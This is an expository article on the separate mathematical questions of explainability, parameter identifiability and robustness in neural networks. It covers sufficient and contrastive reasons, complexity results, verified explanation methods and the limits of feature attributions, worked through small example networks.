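# Explainability, Parameter Identifiability and Robustness in Neural Networks: Three Separate Mathematical Problems

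## What is being asked when a neural network is called a black box?

People call a neural network a "black box" when it lacks explainability, parameter identifiability or robustness. Each of these properties has its own definition, theorems and standard of proof. A network is explainable, in one sense of the word, when someone can trace the reasons for its outputs. Its parameters, the numbers inside it, are identifiable when only one setting of them could produce its behaviour, apart from some harmless relabelling. It is robust when small changes to an input do not change the output.

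### Networks, parameters and functions

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each label the photograph could receive. In between, the numbers pass through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results to a constant called a bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation. A common activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero.

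A neural network's architecture consists of the number of neurons, their arrangement and the choice of activation function. An architecture alone makes no predictions. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes it as a set of networks that share a structure and differ only in their weights and biases. Training searches this set for the network whose predictions are closest, on average, to the known labels of the training examples. A network's weights and biases are its parameters, written as one list θ (theta); "weights" often means both weights and biases. Each θ determines a function f_θ from inputs to outputs, and the realization map takes each θ to its f_θ.

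A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x2 − x1)

This two-neuron network has nine parameters. The first neuron has weights 2 and 1 and bias −1, the second has weights −1 and 1 and bias 0, and the output has weights 1 and −1 and bias 0. The network puts an input in class 1 when its output f is above zero and in class 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 0.5), the first neuron gives ReLU(2 + 0.5 − 1) = 1.5 and the second gives ReLU(−1 + 0.5) = 0, so f(1, 0.5) = 1.5 and the class is 1. At (0, 1), the neurons give 0 and 1, so f(0, 1) = −1 and the class is 0.

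### Published weights and closed boxes

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale popularized the term "black box" in 2015 for systems whose inputs and outputs we can see, though "we cannot tell how one becomes the other" (quoted in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026)). There are at least two possible reasons we cannot tell. One is lack of access. When a company runs a model on its own machines, an outsider can only send inputs and see outputs, and *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) uses "black box" for this kind of access. Publishing the weights solves that problem. The other reason is complexity, and the same review says the networks are so complicated that their internal information is hard to use.

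In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "black box" for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Her example of a proprietary one is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. She reports that a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, is equally accurate. The opposite case is a deep network whose weights are all public but which people understand very little. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) adds that this opacity affects experts as well as users.

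Recent experiments show more clearly that access to a network's weights does not guarantee an understanding of what it computes. In November 2026 Rikiya Takehi of MIT and his collaborators claimed that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, could tell what a small network had been trained to do just from its weights, as Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* reported. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, then tested the limits of this ability. They trained small networks on simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage and planted a known relationship in the data, for example a rise in risk only when two laboratory values were both high. Given all the weights in its prompt and no tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but on networks of 3,457 weights it found the two-value relationship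 in only one run of three.

Liu and Yang also gave Astra a tool for running calculations. Astra then recovered the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, even though the tool exposed only the network's predictions in 12 of those runs. Seeing the weights made no measurable difference. These networks are tiny, with simple relationships deliberately built in, so the result is little evidence about models with billions of weights. But it is enough to show that "the weights are public" does not imply "someone understands the network", or the reverse. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found that leading AI agents could read small networks from their weights but could not yet patch language models.

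The words "explainable" and "interpretable" also vary in meaning. *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) defines explainability, in its strictest sense, as a mathematical account of how a system turns an input into an output. By that definition, the arithmetic that gave f(1, 0.5) = 1.5 is a complete explanation, and any network with published weights is explainable. The paper acknowledges, however, that people find such accounts very difficult to interpret. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models whose form is restricted so that people can follow them. In the usage she criticizes, an "explanation" is a second model that imitates the first, possibly using quite different features. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, observe that the literature often uses the two words interchangeably, though "interpretability" usually refers to how the model works.

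This vocabulary also covers uniqueness and reliability. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that "interpretability" refers to several different ideas. He lists possible meanings of "transparency", including that a person can step through the whole calculation, that each parameter has an intuitive meaning, and that training provably converges to a unique solution. Scorzato, in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, holds that nobody can plausibly assess a model's reliability without interpretability. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) disagree in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, arguing that astronomers can establish the reliability of an opaque method when other methods provide independent checks. Part of the trouble is the word "reliability", which, in the account Doboszewski and Elder draw on, requires trustworthy results only most of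 the time. A classifier can meet that standard even if a tiny change to some particular input flips its class.

### The three questions

Precise statements remove most of this ambiguity. In what follows, c(x) is the class that the network gives to input x, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there exists".

We can't say whether a neural network is explainable until we define what counts as a reason for its output. One mathematically precise definition is the sufficient reason, a set of input features that, when held at their current values, guarantees the predicted class whatever values the other features take. No feature can be removed from the set without losing that guarantee. Because a reason that lists a thousand features is not useful, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, ask whether some set of at most k features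 guarantees the class.

∃S with |S| ≤ k, ∀x′: if x′ agrees with x on every feature in S, then c(x′) = c(x).

Identifiability is the question of whether a different set of weights in the same architecture could produce the same function. Trivial symmetries, which are changes that never alter the function, such as reordering the neurons, do not count as differences.

∀θ′: if f_θ′ = f_θ, then θ′ differs from θ only by trivial symmetries.

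The robustness question is whether the network assigns a different class to any input close to x. Defining "close" requires a radius r and a norm, which is a rule for measuring distance, such as the largest change in any single feature.

∀x′: if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, then c(x′) = c(x).

An x′ that violates this last statement is an adversarial example. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition compares c(x′) with the true label of x, not c(x). Under their definition, a network that assigns the same wrong class to every point near x has adversarial examples there, even though it satisfies the statement above. That statement matches what they call the safe radius, the distance from x to the nearest point that the network classifies differently.

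| Question | Given | Quantified over | Counts as a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability (by sufficient reasons) | Function f, input x, limit k | Candidate explanations (sets of features), and for each set the inputs that share those features | Some set of at most k features forces the class of x |
| Identifiability | Architecture, function f_θ | Parameters θ′ | Every θ′ with the same function matches θ up to trivial symmetries |
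| Robustness | Function f, input x, norm, radius r | Inputs x′ within r of x | Every such x′ has the class of x |

The two-neuron network shows how the work differs from row to row. At the input (1, 0.5), holding x1 at 1 means that the second neuron outputs 0 and f = 1 + x2, which is positive for every permitted x2. So x1 alone forces class 1 and is a reason of size one. For robustness, suppose each input can move by at most 0.1. Then x1 is at least 0.9 and x2 at least 0.4, the second neuron still outputs 0, and f is at least 1.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.2, so the class stays the same and the answer is yes. At radius 0.5 the answer is no, because the input (0.5, 0) gives f = 0 and therefore class 0. Identifiability needs a different kind of argument. Swapping the two neurons gives a different list of nine numbers and the same f, which is harmless, but no calculation at (1, 0.5) can rule out a list that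 differs in a less harmless way and also gives f.

Sufficient reasons and robustness are properties of the function, because they are defined only in terms of inputs and classes. They are therefore the same for any two parameter settings that compute the same f. "The first neuron's weight on x1 is 2" is a property of the parameters, and another network can compute the same f with a different weight. Identifiability is the question of how much of θ can be determined from f_θ. An explanation that consists of a set of input features depends only on the function. An explanation that points to a circuit, a subnetwork said to carry out some behaviour, also depends on the parameters because it refers to particular neurons.

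A small experiment by Liu and Yang illustrates this distinction. Their networks use the activation tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a hidden neuron leaves the network's function unchanged. They shuffled the order of the hidden neurons in two networks of 105 weights and flipped the signs for half of them, which changed every weight but not the function. Astra reported the same relationships as before at nearly the same strengths (2.44 against 2.35 in one network, 1.71 against 1.72 in the other). Liu and Yang also cite re-runs of the MIT work in which the weights were shuffled within their matrices. This does change the function, and identification fell to chance.

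### A comparison with Hadamard's conditions

Jacques Hadamard made a similar three-part distinction in 1902, when he proposed that a problem is well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) lists these conditions as existence, uniqueness and stability, and applies them to inverse problems. In an inverse problem, the goal is to recover an unknown u from a measurement y = Au, where A describes how u produces y. In a medical scan, for example, u is the inside of the body and y is the set of X-ray readings taken around it.

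Each condition can fail separately. Noise can push y outside the values A can produce, so that no u fits. With more unknowns than equations, many u may fit equally well. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) illustrates instability with differentiation, where the measurement is the integral of the desired signal. An error of δ sin(2πkx) in the measurement never exceeds δ in size, but its derivative reaches 2πkδ, so a large enough k makes the reconstruction error large however small δ is.

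Identifiability corresponds to Hadamard's uniqueness condition, but explainability does not correspond to existence, nor robustness to stability. Take A to be the realization map, with the function as the measurement and the parameters as the unknown. Identifiability is then uniqueness, relaxed to permit trivial symmetries. Existence means that some θ produces the given function. This is automatically true if the function came from a network of that architecture, and it has nothing to do with the reasons explainability seeks. Stability would mean that nearly equal functions have nearly equal parameters. Hartmann and Richter (2023), in *Transgressing the boundaries*, point out that closeness in function space does not imply closeness in parameter space, nor the reverse. A network could lack this stability and still be perfectly robust at a given input, because robustness involves running the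 network forwards and comparing one input with another, without recovering anything.

Continuity is the wrong test for robustness because every ReLU network computes a continuous function f. The class changes where f crosses zero, and robustness depends on how far from x that happens. Existence is also the wrong test for explainability, because some set of features that forces the class always exists. Barceló and colleagues note that the complete input is one such set, so the difficulty is finding a small one. Hadamard's conditions describe one unknown, one set of data and one map between them. The three questions here involve different objects, so answering yes to all three does not make any single problem well-posed.

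### How hard the questions are to answer

A well-defined question can still be infeasible to answer by checking every input. A network with 30 yes/no features has about a billion possible inputs, which a computer can check. With 300 features there are more than 10^90, which is too many to check. Complexity theory classifies problems by whether any algorithm could avoid this exponential growth in work on every instance.

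The complexity class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. "Can flipping at most k features change the class?" is in NP because an altered input can prove a yes, and running the network on that input checks the proof. The complexity class co-NP contains the problems whose no-answers have such proofs. "Does this set of features force the class?" is in co-NP because a single counterexample proves a no. A yes may have no short proof, since it must hold for every possible setting of the remaining features. A problem is co-NP-complete when it is in co-NP and is at least as hard as every other problem there. A fast algorithm for one co-NP-complete problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem in co-NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

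Sigma-2 problems put a "there exists" before the "for every", as does the question of whether a short reason exists. Even when the right set S is suggested, checking that it forces the class is itself a co-NP problem. Barceló and colleagues describe Sigma-2 using an oracle, an imaginary helper that solves any NP problem in a single step. Sigma-2 contains the problems that would be in NP if algorithms could consult such an oracle. The Sigma-2-complete problems are the hardest in Sigma-2, and researchers strongly believe they are harder than any problem in NP or co-NP.

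For ReLU networks with binary inputs, Barceló and colleagues proved that deciding whether flipping at most k features can change the output is NP-complete, that checking whether a given set of features suffices to fix the output is co-NP-complete, and that deciding whether some set of at most k features suffices is Sigma-2-complete. All three problems have fast algorithms for a perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. An input x is robust within k flips if flipping at most k of its features cannot change the output, so deciding robustness in this sense is co-NP-complete. Finding a short explanation is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy and, as far as anyone knows, harder, although both questions concern only the function the network computes. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that complexity is the right measure of interpretability, which most definitions tie to human judgment.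 Their framework also leaves out identifiability, because it covers questions about a model and a particular input, and identifiability involves no particular input.

Completeness concerns the worst cases as networks grow, so questions about a particular network can still have quick answers. For example, the reason and the radius at (1, 0.5) each took one line of arithmetic to find.

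## When have the reasons for an output been traced to its inputs?

Researchers give two main formal answers to this question. One is a set of input features that determines the class, and the other is an attribution, which gives each feature a score meant to measure its contribution to the output. The two answers can differ even on the two-neuron network. At the input (1, 0.5), feature 1 determines the class by itself, so feature 2 is not part of the reason, yet a widely used attribution method gives feature 2 a fifth of the total score.

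### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A set of features S is sufficient for an input x, as defined earlier, when fixing those features forces the class. It is contrastive when changing those features alone can alter the class:

∃x′: x′ agrees with x on every feature outside S, and c(x′) ≠ c(x).

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, treat sufficient and contrastive reasons as answers to two everyday questions: what is enough to justify the prediction, and what would have to change to flip it. A sufficient set stays sufficient when features are added, and a contrastive set stays contrastive, so the informative sets are those with no unnecessary features. These are called sufficient reasons and contrastive reasons, respectively.

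At (1, 0.5), {1} is sufficient, as calculated earlier. Fixing x2 at 0.5 does not determine the class, because x1 = 0 gives f = −0.5. So {1} is the only sufficient reason and the only contrastive reason.

The input (0.5, 0.1) has the same class but a different reason. Its output is f = 0.1. If x1 stays at 0.5 and x2 falls to 0, then f = 0 and the class becomes 0. If x2 stays at 0.1 and x1 falls to 0, then f = −0.1 and the class also becomes 0. Neither feature alone guarantees the class, so the only sufficient reason is {1, 2}. Changing either feature can flip the class, so {1} and {2} are both contrastive reasons.

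The two kinds of reason determine each other. A set S of features fails to be sufficient exactly when some x′ agrees with x on S but gets another class, which is also the condition for the remaining features to be contrastive. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. Otherwise, some contrastive reason would lie entirely outside the set, and changing its features could change the class. When the set does share a feature with every contrastive reason, the features outside it contain no contrastive reason, so changing them cannot change the class.

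A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. The sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive reasons, and vice versa. At (0.5, 0.1), the only minimal set that shares an element with both {1} and {2} is {1, 2}, and the minimal sets that share an element with {1, 2} are {1} and {2}.

An input can have several sufficient reasons of different lengths. For example, suppose a perceptron has three yes/no features and outputs class 1 when 2x1 + x2 + x3 is above 1.5. At the input (1, 1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees class 1, and so do features 2 and 3 together. The sufficient reasons are therefore {1} and {2, 3}, and neither contains an unnecessary feature. The contrastive reasons are {1, 2} and {1, 3}.

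### Freeing one feature at a time

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to find a sufficient reason. The method starts with S as the set of all features, which is always sufficient. It takes the features in some order and checks, for each one, whether S would still force the class without it. If so, the method removes the feature from S, which leaves it free to vary. Otherwise, the feature stays in S. After the last feature, S is a sufficient reason.

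One pass is enough because a feature that was necessary when S was larger remains necessary after the procedure removes others.

At (1, 0.5) the procedure first tests feature 1 and keeps it because setting x1 = 0 changes the class. It then frees feature 2 because f = 1 + x2 stays positive, which leaves {1} as the reason. On the three-feature perceptron, the result depends on the order in which features are tested. If the procedure starts with feature 1, it frees that feature because features 2 and 3 still determine the class, and it ends with {2, 3}. If it starts with feature 2, it ends with the shorter reason {1}. So the procedure guarantees a reason with no unnecessary features, but not necessarily the shortest one.

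Choosing the order is also a practical problem. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to find out. A program can't avoid this by checking each feature separately and freeing all the ones that pass. For example, at (1, 1, 1) the perceptron keeps its class when feature 1 or feature 2 varies alone, but not when both vary.

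If changing one feature alone flips the class, that feature is a contrastive reason by itself. By the duality between contrastive and sufficient reasons, it therefore belongs to every sufficient reason. A program can search for all such features at once.

### The cost of finding a reason

Each step of the procedure needs a proof about every setting of the free features. Barceló and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks with yes/no inputs, this check is co-NP-complete, and that deciding whether a reason of at most k features exists is Sigma-2-complete. The two results differ because finding a reason from which no feature can be removed takes one check per feature, while finding a shortest reason may require a search through the possible sets of features, with a hard check for each.

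Both tasks are quick for a perceptron because each feature affects the total separately. In the example above, the total at (1, 1, 1) is 4, which exceeds the threshold by a margin of 2.5. Freeing feature 1 can lower the total by 2, and freeing either of the others can lower it by 1. An algorithm can find a shortest reason by sorting the features by how much freeing each one can lower the total, then keeping features from the top of the list until freeing all the rest would lower the total by less than the margin. Here, keeping feature 1 is enough, since freeing the other two can lower the total by only 2.

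These results support the common belief that linear models are easier to explain than deep networks, but the ranking of models depends on the question. For decision trees, checking a set is fast but finding a shortest reason is NP-hard, so perceptrons do better on the second task. Barceló and colleagues also asked how many settings of the remaining features give class 1 when some features are fixed. This number can be computed quickly for decision trees, but computing it is #P-complete for both perceptrons and deep networks, which makes it one of the hardest problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. They also found questions that are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones.

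Most networks take continuous inputs, so restricting inputs to yes/no values is a serious limitation. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) showed that finding a shortest reason is also hard for ReLU networks with any discrete or continuous inputs, when the free features can move only within a set distance. A continuous input has infinitely many values, so their proof guesses which ReLUs are on and which are off instead of checking every value. Once that pattern is fixed the network is linear, and there are only finitely many patterns.

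They also ruled out good approximations in general. With n features, it is Sigma-2-hard to find a reason guaranteed to be within a factor of n^(1/2 − ε) of the shortest, for any ε above zero. With 10,000 features, n^(1/2) is 100. Two other versions of the problem look easier. In one, the free features all take fixed "blank" values, and in the other, the class need only hold with a certain probability. The factor for both is even worse, n^(1 − ε), although the problem is only NP-hard. Returning the complete input already achieves a factor of n, so no fast method can do much better on these two versions in the worst case, unless P = NP.

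Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that these theorems do not determine how long a heuristic takes on real networks. Measured results are therefore the better guide to what is possible today.

### How large a network can have proven reasons?

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues made the procedure faster by running most checks on a smaller network. They merge neurons that behave similarly and bound the error this introduces. If a set of features forces the class in the smaller network despite that error, it also forces the class in the original. When a check fails, they test whether the failure is real. If it isn't, they undo some of the merging and try again.

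They compared this with running every check on the original network, using three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and GTSRB (traffic signs). In every explanation, the free pixels could change only within a set distance. The table gives the average number of pixels left in the explanation when time ran out.

| Images | Time limit | Original network | With merged neurons |
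|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 seconds | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 seconds | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 10,000 seconds | 502 | 231 |

Both methods would reach the same reason given unlimited time, so their reasons differ in length only because the computation didn't finish. When both ran to the end, merging cut the average time per image from 208 to 122 seconds on MNIST and from about 6.5 to 2.8 hours on GTSRB.

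Bassan and colleagues also tested two faster methods, Anchors and SIS, which sample some values of the free features instead of checking them all. On 100 images from each collection, the sets that Anchors returned were sufficient for 25% of images in MNIST, 3% in CIFAR-10 and 17% in GTSRB. The figures for SIS were 22%, 0% and 6%. Sampling can easily miss the few settings that change the class, and a single such setting makes a set insufficient.

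These methods can handle larger networks when they have less to prove. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), explanations proven to contain no unnecessary input features are hard to obtain except for small networks with tens of nonlinear activations, or inputs with few features. The paper's method handles networks with hundreds of thousands of activations, but only by changing the definition of such an explanation.

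The usual procedure treats a feature as part of the reason whenever the verifier, the program that checks it, runs out of time. De Palma and colleagues instead sort features into three groups. Invariants are those the verifier has proved can vary without changing the class. Counterfactuals are those for which it found an input with a different class. Unknowns are those on which it ran out of time, and their procedure lets these vary in later checks, as it does invariants.

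They illustrate the effect with a small network that classifies breast tumours from nine features. The usual procedure returns features 6, 7 and 9, but the verifier finds a change of class only for feature 6 and runs out of time on the other two. Under the new definition, feature 7 becomes an unknown and continues to vary. This lets the verifier find a change of class for features 8 and 9, although the usual procedure had freed feature 8 as irrelevant.

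Neither list is false. The usual one is a sufficient set that may include features it doesn't need. The new one contains features 6, 7, 8 and 9, but marks which of them have been shown to change the class. The new list depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the function, so two people with different computers could get different explanations of the same output.

Boumazouza and colleagues also accepted less precise explanations to handle larger networks. Their method computes a linear upper bound on how much each feature, if left free to vary, could shift the output toward another class. It then frees a group of features together when the sum of their bounds stays within the available margin. Choosing the largest such group is a knapsack problem, like packing as many items as possible under a weight limit. The features that stay fixed are proven sufficient for the prediction,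 but they can include unnecessary ones because the bounds overestimate. They report the first formal explanations of this approximate kind for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10.

### Are sufficient reasons too long to be useful?

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even the shorter of the two average explanations in the table covers about a quarter of the image. De Palma and colleagues show a digit for which the usual explanation, on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, covers so much of the image that they call it too large to be meaningful. Bassan, Huang and Katz describe this as a common criticism of the definition itself, under which a sufficient reason must hold for every setting of the free features, including unrealistic images of random static. Bassan, Eliav and Gur add that inputs mixing real and substituted values may be unlike anything in the training data,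 so the network's behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

An explanation can be long partly because of the function itself. Suppose a network gives class 1 only when all of 100 yes/no features are on. At the input with every feature on, the only sufficient reason contains all 100 features, and no algorithm can shorten it. But each feature is also a contrastive reason by itself, so "switching off any one of these would change the class" is a short and complete explanation. If the network instead gives class 1 when at least one feature is on, the same input has 100 sufficient reasons of one feature each and a single contrastive reason of 100 features. Choosing the right kind of reason can therefore shorten the explanation without weakening the guarantee, although some functions have long reasons of both kinds.

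Another reply requires the class to hold with probability at least δ, instead of always. This removes the influence of rare settings, but it makes the result depend on a distribution over inputs, and fixing more features can now lower the probability that the class holds. Suppose each of two switches is on one time in ten, independently, and the class is 1 when the switches agree. Both are on at the input we want to explain. With nothing fixed, the switches agree with probability 0.82. With one switch fixed as on, they agree with probability 0.1. For δ = 0.8, the empty set and the full set both qualify, but neither switch alone does. The procedure that frees one feature at a time starts with both switches fixed, fails to free either and stops, although freeing both would meet the threshold.

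The probabilistic definition also makes reasons harder to compute. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that even finding a set with no unnecessary features for a single input is then NP-hard, even for decision trees, as Bassan, Huang and Katz report. Bassan, Huang and Katz proved that this is also NP-hard for neural networks when the distribution is a fixed dataset. They also showed that, for these networks, no fast method can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest size unless P = NP, even when the dataset contains one example. The problem becomes much easier, they found, if the probability is averaged over all inputs. Fixing more features then never lowers the average, and a procedure that frees one feature at a time works in polynomial time for any fast-to-run model on a fixed dataset. Such averages could help someone audit a model as a whole, but they do not explain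 why the model refused a particular person's application.

Networks can also be built so that the reasons for their outputs are short or easy to find. Bassan, Eliav and Gur train a network to output a set of features along with its prediction. During training, they run the network again with the features outside the set changed, and penalize the network if the predicted class differs. They also penalize large sets. They report that the explanations are short and the predictions about as accurate as before. But the penalty only encourages the set to be sufficient, so proving that a particular set is sufficient still requires the same hard check.

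*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) retains provable explanations by restricting the type of network. A neural additive model has the form f(x) = β + f1(x1) + … + fn(xn), where each fi is a small network that takes a single feature as input. As with the perceptron, the most that changing one feature can push the output towards a different prediction does not depend on the other features. The algorithm bounds these amounts closely enough to sort the features by them, then uses binary search to find how many features it must keep. After the sorting, the number of checks needed to find a shortest reason grows with the logarithm of n, whereas a general network may need exponentially many.

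An additive model cannot represent interactions between features inside the sum. The two-neuron network is not additive, since its first neuron turns on or off depending on both inputs. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers f by 1 when x1 = 0 but raises it by 1 when x1 = 1.

Bassan, Huang and Katz cite studies in which people predicted a model's outputs better with sufficient or contrastive explanations than with additive scores. But one of those studies introduced Anchors, a method whose explanations were usually not sufficient in the tests above. So the explanations that helped people may not be the ones that were proved sufficient.

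The objection that reasons are too long seems strongest for images, where each feature is a pixel that means little by itself. If a model has ten named inputs, such as income and age, a reason can list at most ten items, and the model's owner can easily check most of them.

### Scoring features instead

An attribution gives every feature a number instead of choosing a set of features. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines two properties, or axioms, that many people regard as signs of a trustworthy method. Both involve a baseline, which is an input or a distribution of inputs used for comparison.

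Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output at x and the average output over the baseline:

φ1 + … + φn = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

Linearity applies to models that are sums of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = f1(x1) + … + fn(xn). It requires feature j to get the same score it would get if fj were the whole model. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, satisfy both axioms.

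Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline input b to x and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

φj = (xj − bj) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xj (b + α(x − b)) dα.

Take b = (0, 0) and x = (1, 0.5) in the two-neuron network. The points on the line are (α, 0.5α), with α running from 0 to 1. The second neuron is off all the way, since 0.5α − α is never positive. The first neuron turns on when 2.5α − 1 is above zero, which happens at α = 0.4. From there to α = 1, the slope of f is 2 in x1 and 1 in x2. The scores are

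φ1 = 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 and φ2 = 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.3.

The scores add up to 1.5, which equals f(1, 0.5) − f(0, 0), as completeness requires. Feature 2 scores 0.3 because the scores explain the size of f, and this feature raises it. The sufficient reason explains the sign of f, and the class would be 1 for any value of x2.

The scores also depend on the baseline, as this table for the same input shows.

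| Baseline | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 2.67 | −0.17 | 2.5 |

With the baseline (1, 0), the feature that forces the class scores zero because it has the same value in the baseline and the input. Each row is correct. The second explains why f is 1.5 instead of 1, and the third explains why it is 1.5 instead of −1. But someone who sees only the scores could draw three different conclusions about what the class depends on.

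Choosing a different method changes the result again. SHAP averages the change in output from switching each feature from its baseline value to its actual one, over all the orders in which the features could be switched. For the baseline (0, 0), switching feature 1 first adds 1 and switching it second adds 2, for an average of 1.5. Switching feature 2 first subtracts 0.5 and switching it second adds 0.5, for an average of zero, even though raising x2 by 0.1 at this input raises f by 0.1. The scores (1.2, 0.3) and (1.5, 0) both satisfy the two axioms, so the axioms do not determine which is right.

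### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the difficulty is general. They consider a user who sees only the attribution, not the rest of the model, and wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value. The user might be deciding between two possibilities, such as whether the output rises or falls with the feature. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether to raise or lower some figure on the form.

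The theorem has two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. The second is that the class of possible models contains functions that show either behaviour near x and continue elsewhere in any way that two linear pieces allow. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Linear models do not, and most attribution methods give correct answers for them.

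Under these assumptions, any rule for deciding between the two possibilities from a complete and linear attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Here specificity is the lowest probability, across all models with the first possible behaviour, that the rule correctly accepts the first possibility. Sensitivity is the corresponding probability for the second possibility. If a rule ignores the model and tosses a coin, its specificity and sensitivity add up to 1, and each is one half if the coin is fair. "No better than random guessing" means that a rule based on attributions cannot guarantee a better combination than such a coin.

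A feature can have the same score in two models even if their outputs move in opposite directions when it changes slightly. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 6 ReLU(x − 0.5), with baseline 0 and current input 1. Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any attribution method that satisfies completeness gives the single feature a score of 1 in both. But near the input, f is rising and g is falling. The score depends only on the functions' values at the two endpoints, so it doesn't determine the slope at the input, which is what the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that one can always adjust a model far from x to produce any desired attribution at x, without changing the model's behaviour near x.

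The theorem concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so attributions could still work well on typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues addressed this possibility in two ways. First, they took the simple models ax^n − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, and proved that for certain baselines the sign of the score differs from that of the slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time.

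Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether an attribution could identify the better direction to change a feature and which features affect the output. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on the slope near x did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to random on images. This is fairly strong evidence that the problem is not limited to the worst case, though only for these tasks and the moderately sized networks they trained.

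Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the slope correctly detects whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature. This guarantee does not extend to larger changes, because they may turn a ReLU on or off.

They propose stating the task first and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature affects the output within some range, they evaluate the model at many values in that range. This works when the output has a known limit on how fast it can change, so a large change between neighbouring points cannot go unnoticed. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so the method is not feasible for a whole image.

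On the two-neuron network, the same approach needs only one evaluation of f and a bound on its slope. The slope of f in x2 never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and f(1, 0.5) = 1.5. With x1 fixed at 1, x2 can move by at most 0.5, so f stays at or above 1. This proves that {1} is sufficient.

### Rankings of features that move together

Many users of attributions look only at the ranking of the features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, May 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, examines what happens to rankings when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. It considers a feature's overall importance in a model, such as its average absolute SHAP score, and defines three properties. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score. It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training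 might produce. It is complete if it orders every pair of features, a property unrelated to the completeness axiom.

They prove that no ranking has all three properties if, for each pair of collinear features, one model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. They call this assumption the Rashomon property. In the proof, a complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for every model. The ranking is therefore not faithful to a model that scores the other feature higher.

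The result follows almost directly from the assumption, which could hold when two features are equal in every training example. A model that uses only the first feature then fits the data exactly as well as one that uses only the second. Caraker and colleagues argue that the assumed property is inevitable for training methods that treat the features symmetrically and involve some randomness. They acknowledge that they have only an informal proof of one step, which is that two such features almost never receive exactly equal scores.

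They checked the main theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. This shows that the conclusion follows from the assumption, but not that the assumption holds for a particular kind of model. Their most precise results concern gradient-boosted decision trees. For neural networks, they claim the result only when training makes one feature dominant in each group of correlated features.

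The preprint also wrongly credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. The mistake does not affect the four-line proof, but it is a reason to treat the preprint's other claims with some caution until others have examined them, including its report that rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets.

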